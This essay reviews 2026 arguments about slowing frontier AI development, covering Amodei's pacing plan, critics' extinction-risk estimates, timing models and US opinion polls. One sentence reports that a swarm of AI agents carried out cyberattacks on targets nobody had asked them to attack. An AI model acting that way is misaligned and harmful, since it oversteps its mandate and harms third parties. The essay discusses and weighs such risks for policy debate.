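In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that rushing would be reckless, but that refusing to build AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. The first outcome would follow if everyone refused, and people would lose the cures that AI might have brought. The second would follow if only some countries refused, because AI would still arrive, but from developers he trusts less. Someone could accept a large risk to avoid one outcome and only a small risk to avoid the other.

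Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

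In the timing model, delaying a launch with a 20% risk by two years is worthwhile for people now alive if the delay brings the risk below about 16%. By that standard, Amodei doesn't need to be very optimistic about safety research, as long as rivals also slow down.

His plan is meant to make sure that they do. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with employee-like access, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He acknowledges that competing companies may face legal obstacles to some kinds of coordination and will need government support. In the two-developer example, the evaluators make racing visible, and the agreements could give each side a reason to wait.

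*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. It argues that developers can make the risk much smaller, so how they build AI matters as well as whether they do. This is a fair criticism of the now-or-never model, in which the launch risk never changes. But most of the people at risk don't work at an AI company, so their odds still depend on other people's decisions.

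Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. That promise is in tension with his worry about rivals, because if others carried on, stopping would remove only Anthropic's share of the danger and would not lessen the fear that an authoritarian state might develop powerful AI first.

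He also argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. So Anthropic could lower the risk of each launch and also make the launches happen sooner. Outsiders can't easily judge which effect is larger, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

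In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, but an agreement among three or four such men would still fall far short of democratic consent. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

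Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he explains that this figure is rough and reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and probably won't be settled until it is too late to change course. He concludes that we should pause now.

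Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, also sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He wants the leading companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their work from theft, although fear of a rival is usually a reason to hurry. Otherwise, as Patel (2026) summarises the interview in *Paul Christiano*, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

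In a November interview with the investment firm a16z, Bostrom backed temporary pauses for safety but feared permanent restraint. His paper takes a similar position. That position is closer to Irving's than the 97% figure might suggest, because in Bostrom's model a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about nine years.

### What the public thinks

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So competing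 with China, the usual argument for racing to develop AI, doesn't seem to be a high priority for most adults, though the poll didn't ask them to choose between the two goals.

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. In another Quinnipiac poll from the same week, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, so AI was at least becoming the election issue Häggström wants it to be. He also wants voters to be well informed, which is harder to measure.

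CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mix of hope and worry, and reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. These views fit the timing model better than either extreme of the now-or-never choice, because someone who wants the benefits and thinks the risk will fall should want a delay.

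Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people arriving at an event at Harvard, whose average answer was 50.5%. The results are hard to compare directly because the Harvard respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Neither survey covered how much risk would be worth taking.

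No major poll seems to have directly asked people whether they would accept a risk of extinction for the benefits of superintelligence. A small website, *should we build asi*, does. In its scenario, experts can build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of creating a utopia, in which nobody has to die of disease and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of killing every human being. They will build it only if a majority votes yes. The website's visitors don't represent the world's population, but a proper survey could use much the same wording.

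Even a good survey would need a second question to find out why people voted no. Some might think a 10% risk is never worth taking, while others might expect better odds in ten years. The first view conflicts with nearly every calculation based on people's own lifespans, while the second agrees with most of them. Respondents would also need to know what would happen after a no vote and whether rivals would respect the result.

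If a large majority of the world's population clearly voted to accept the risk, that would largely answer Häggström's objection. But the vote would leave out children and everyone not yet born, who on an impersonal view have the most at stake. It also couldn't establish how large the risk is. Voters who accepted a 10% risk wouldn't have agreed to the 50% that Irving expects, and so far nobody can tell them which of the two they would be taking.
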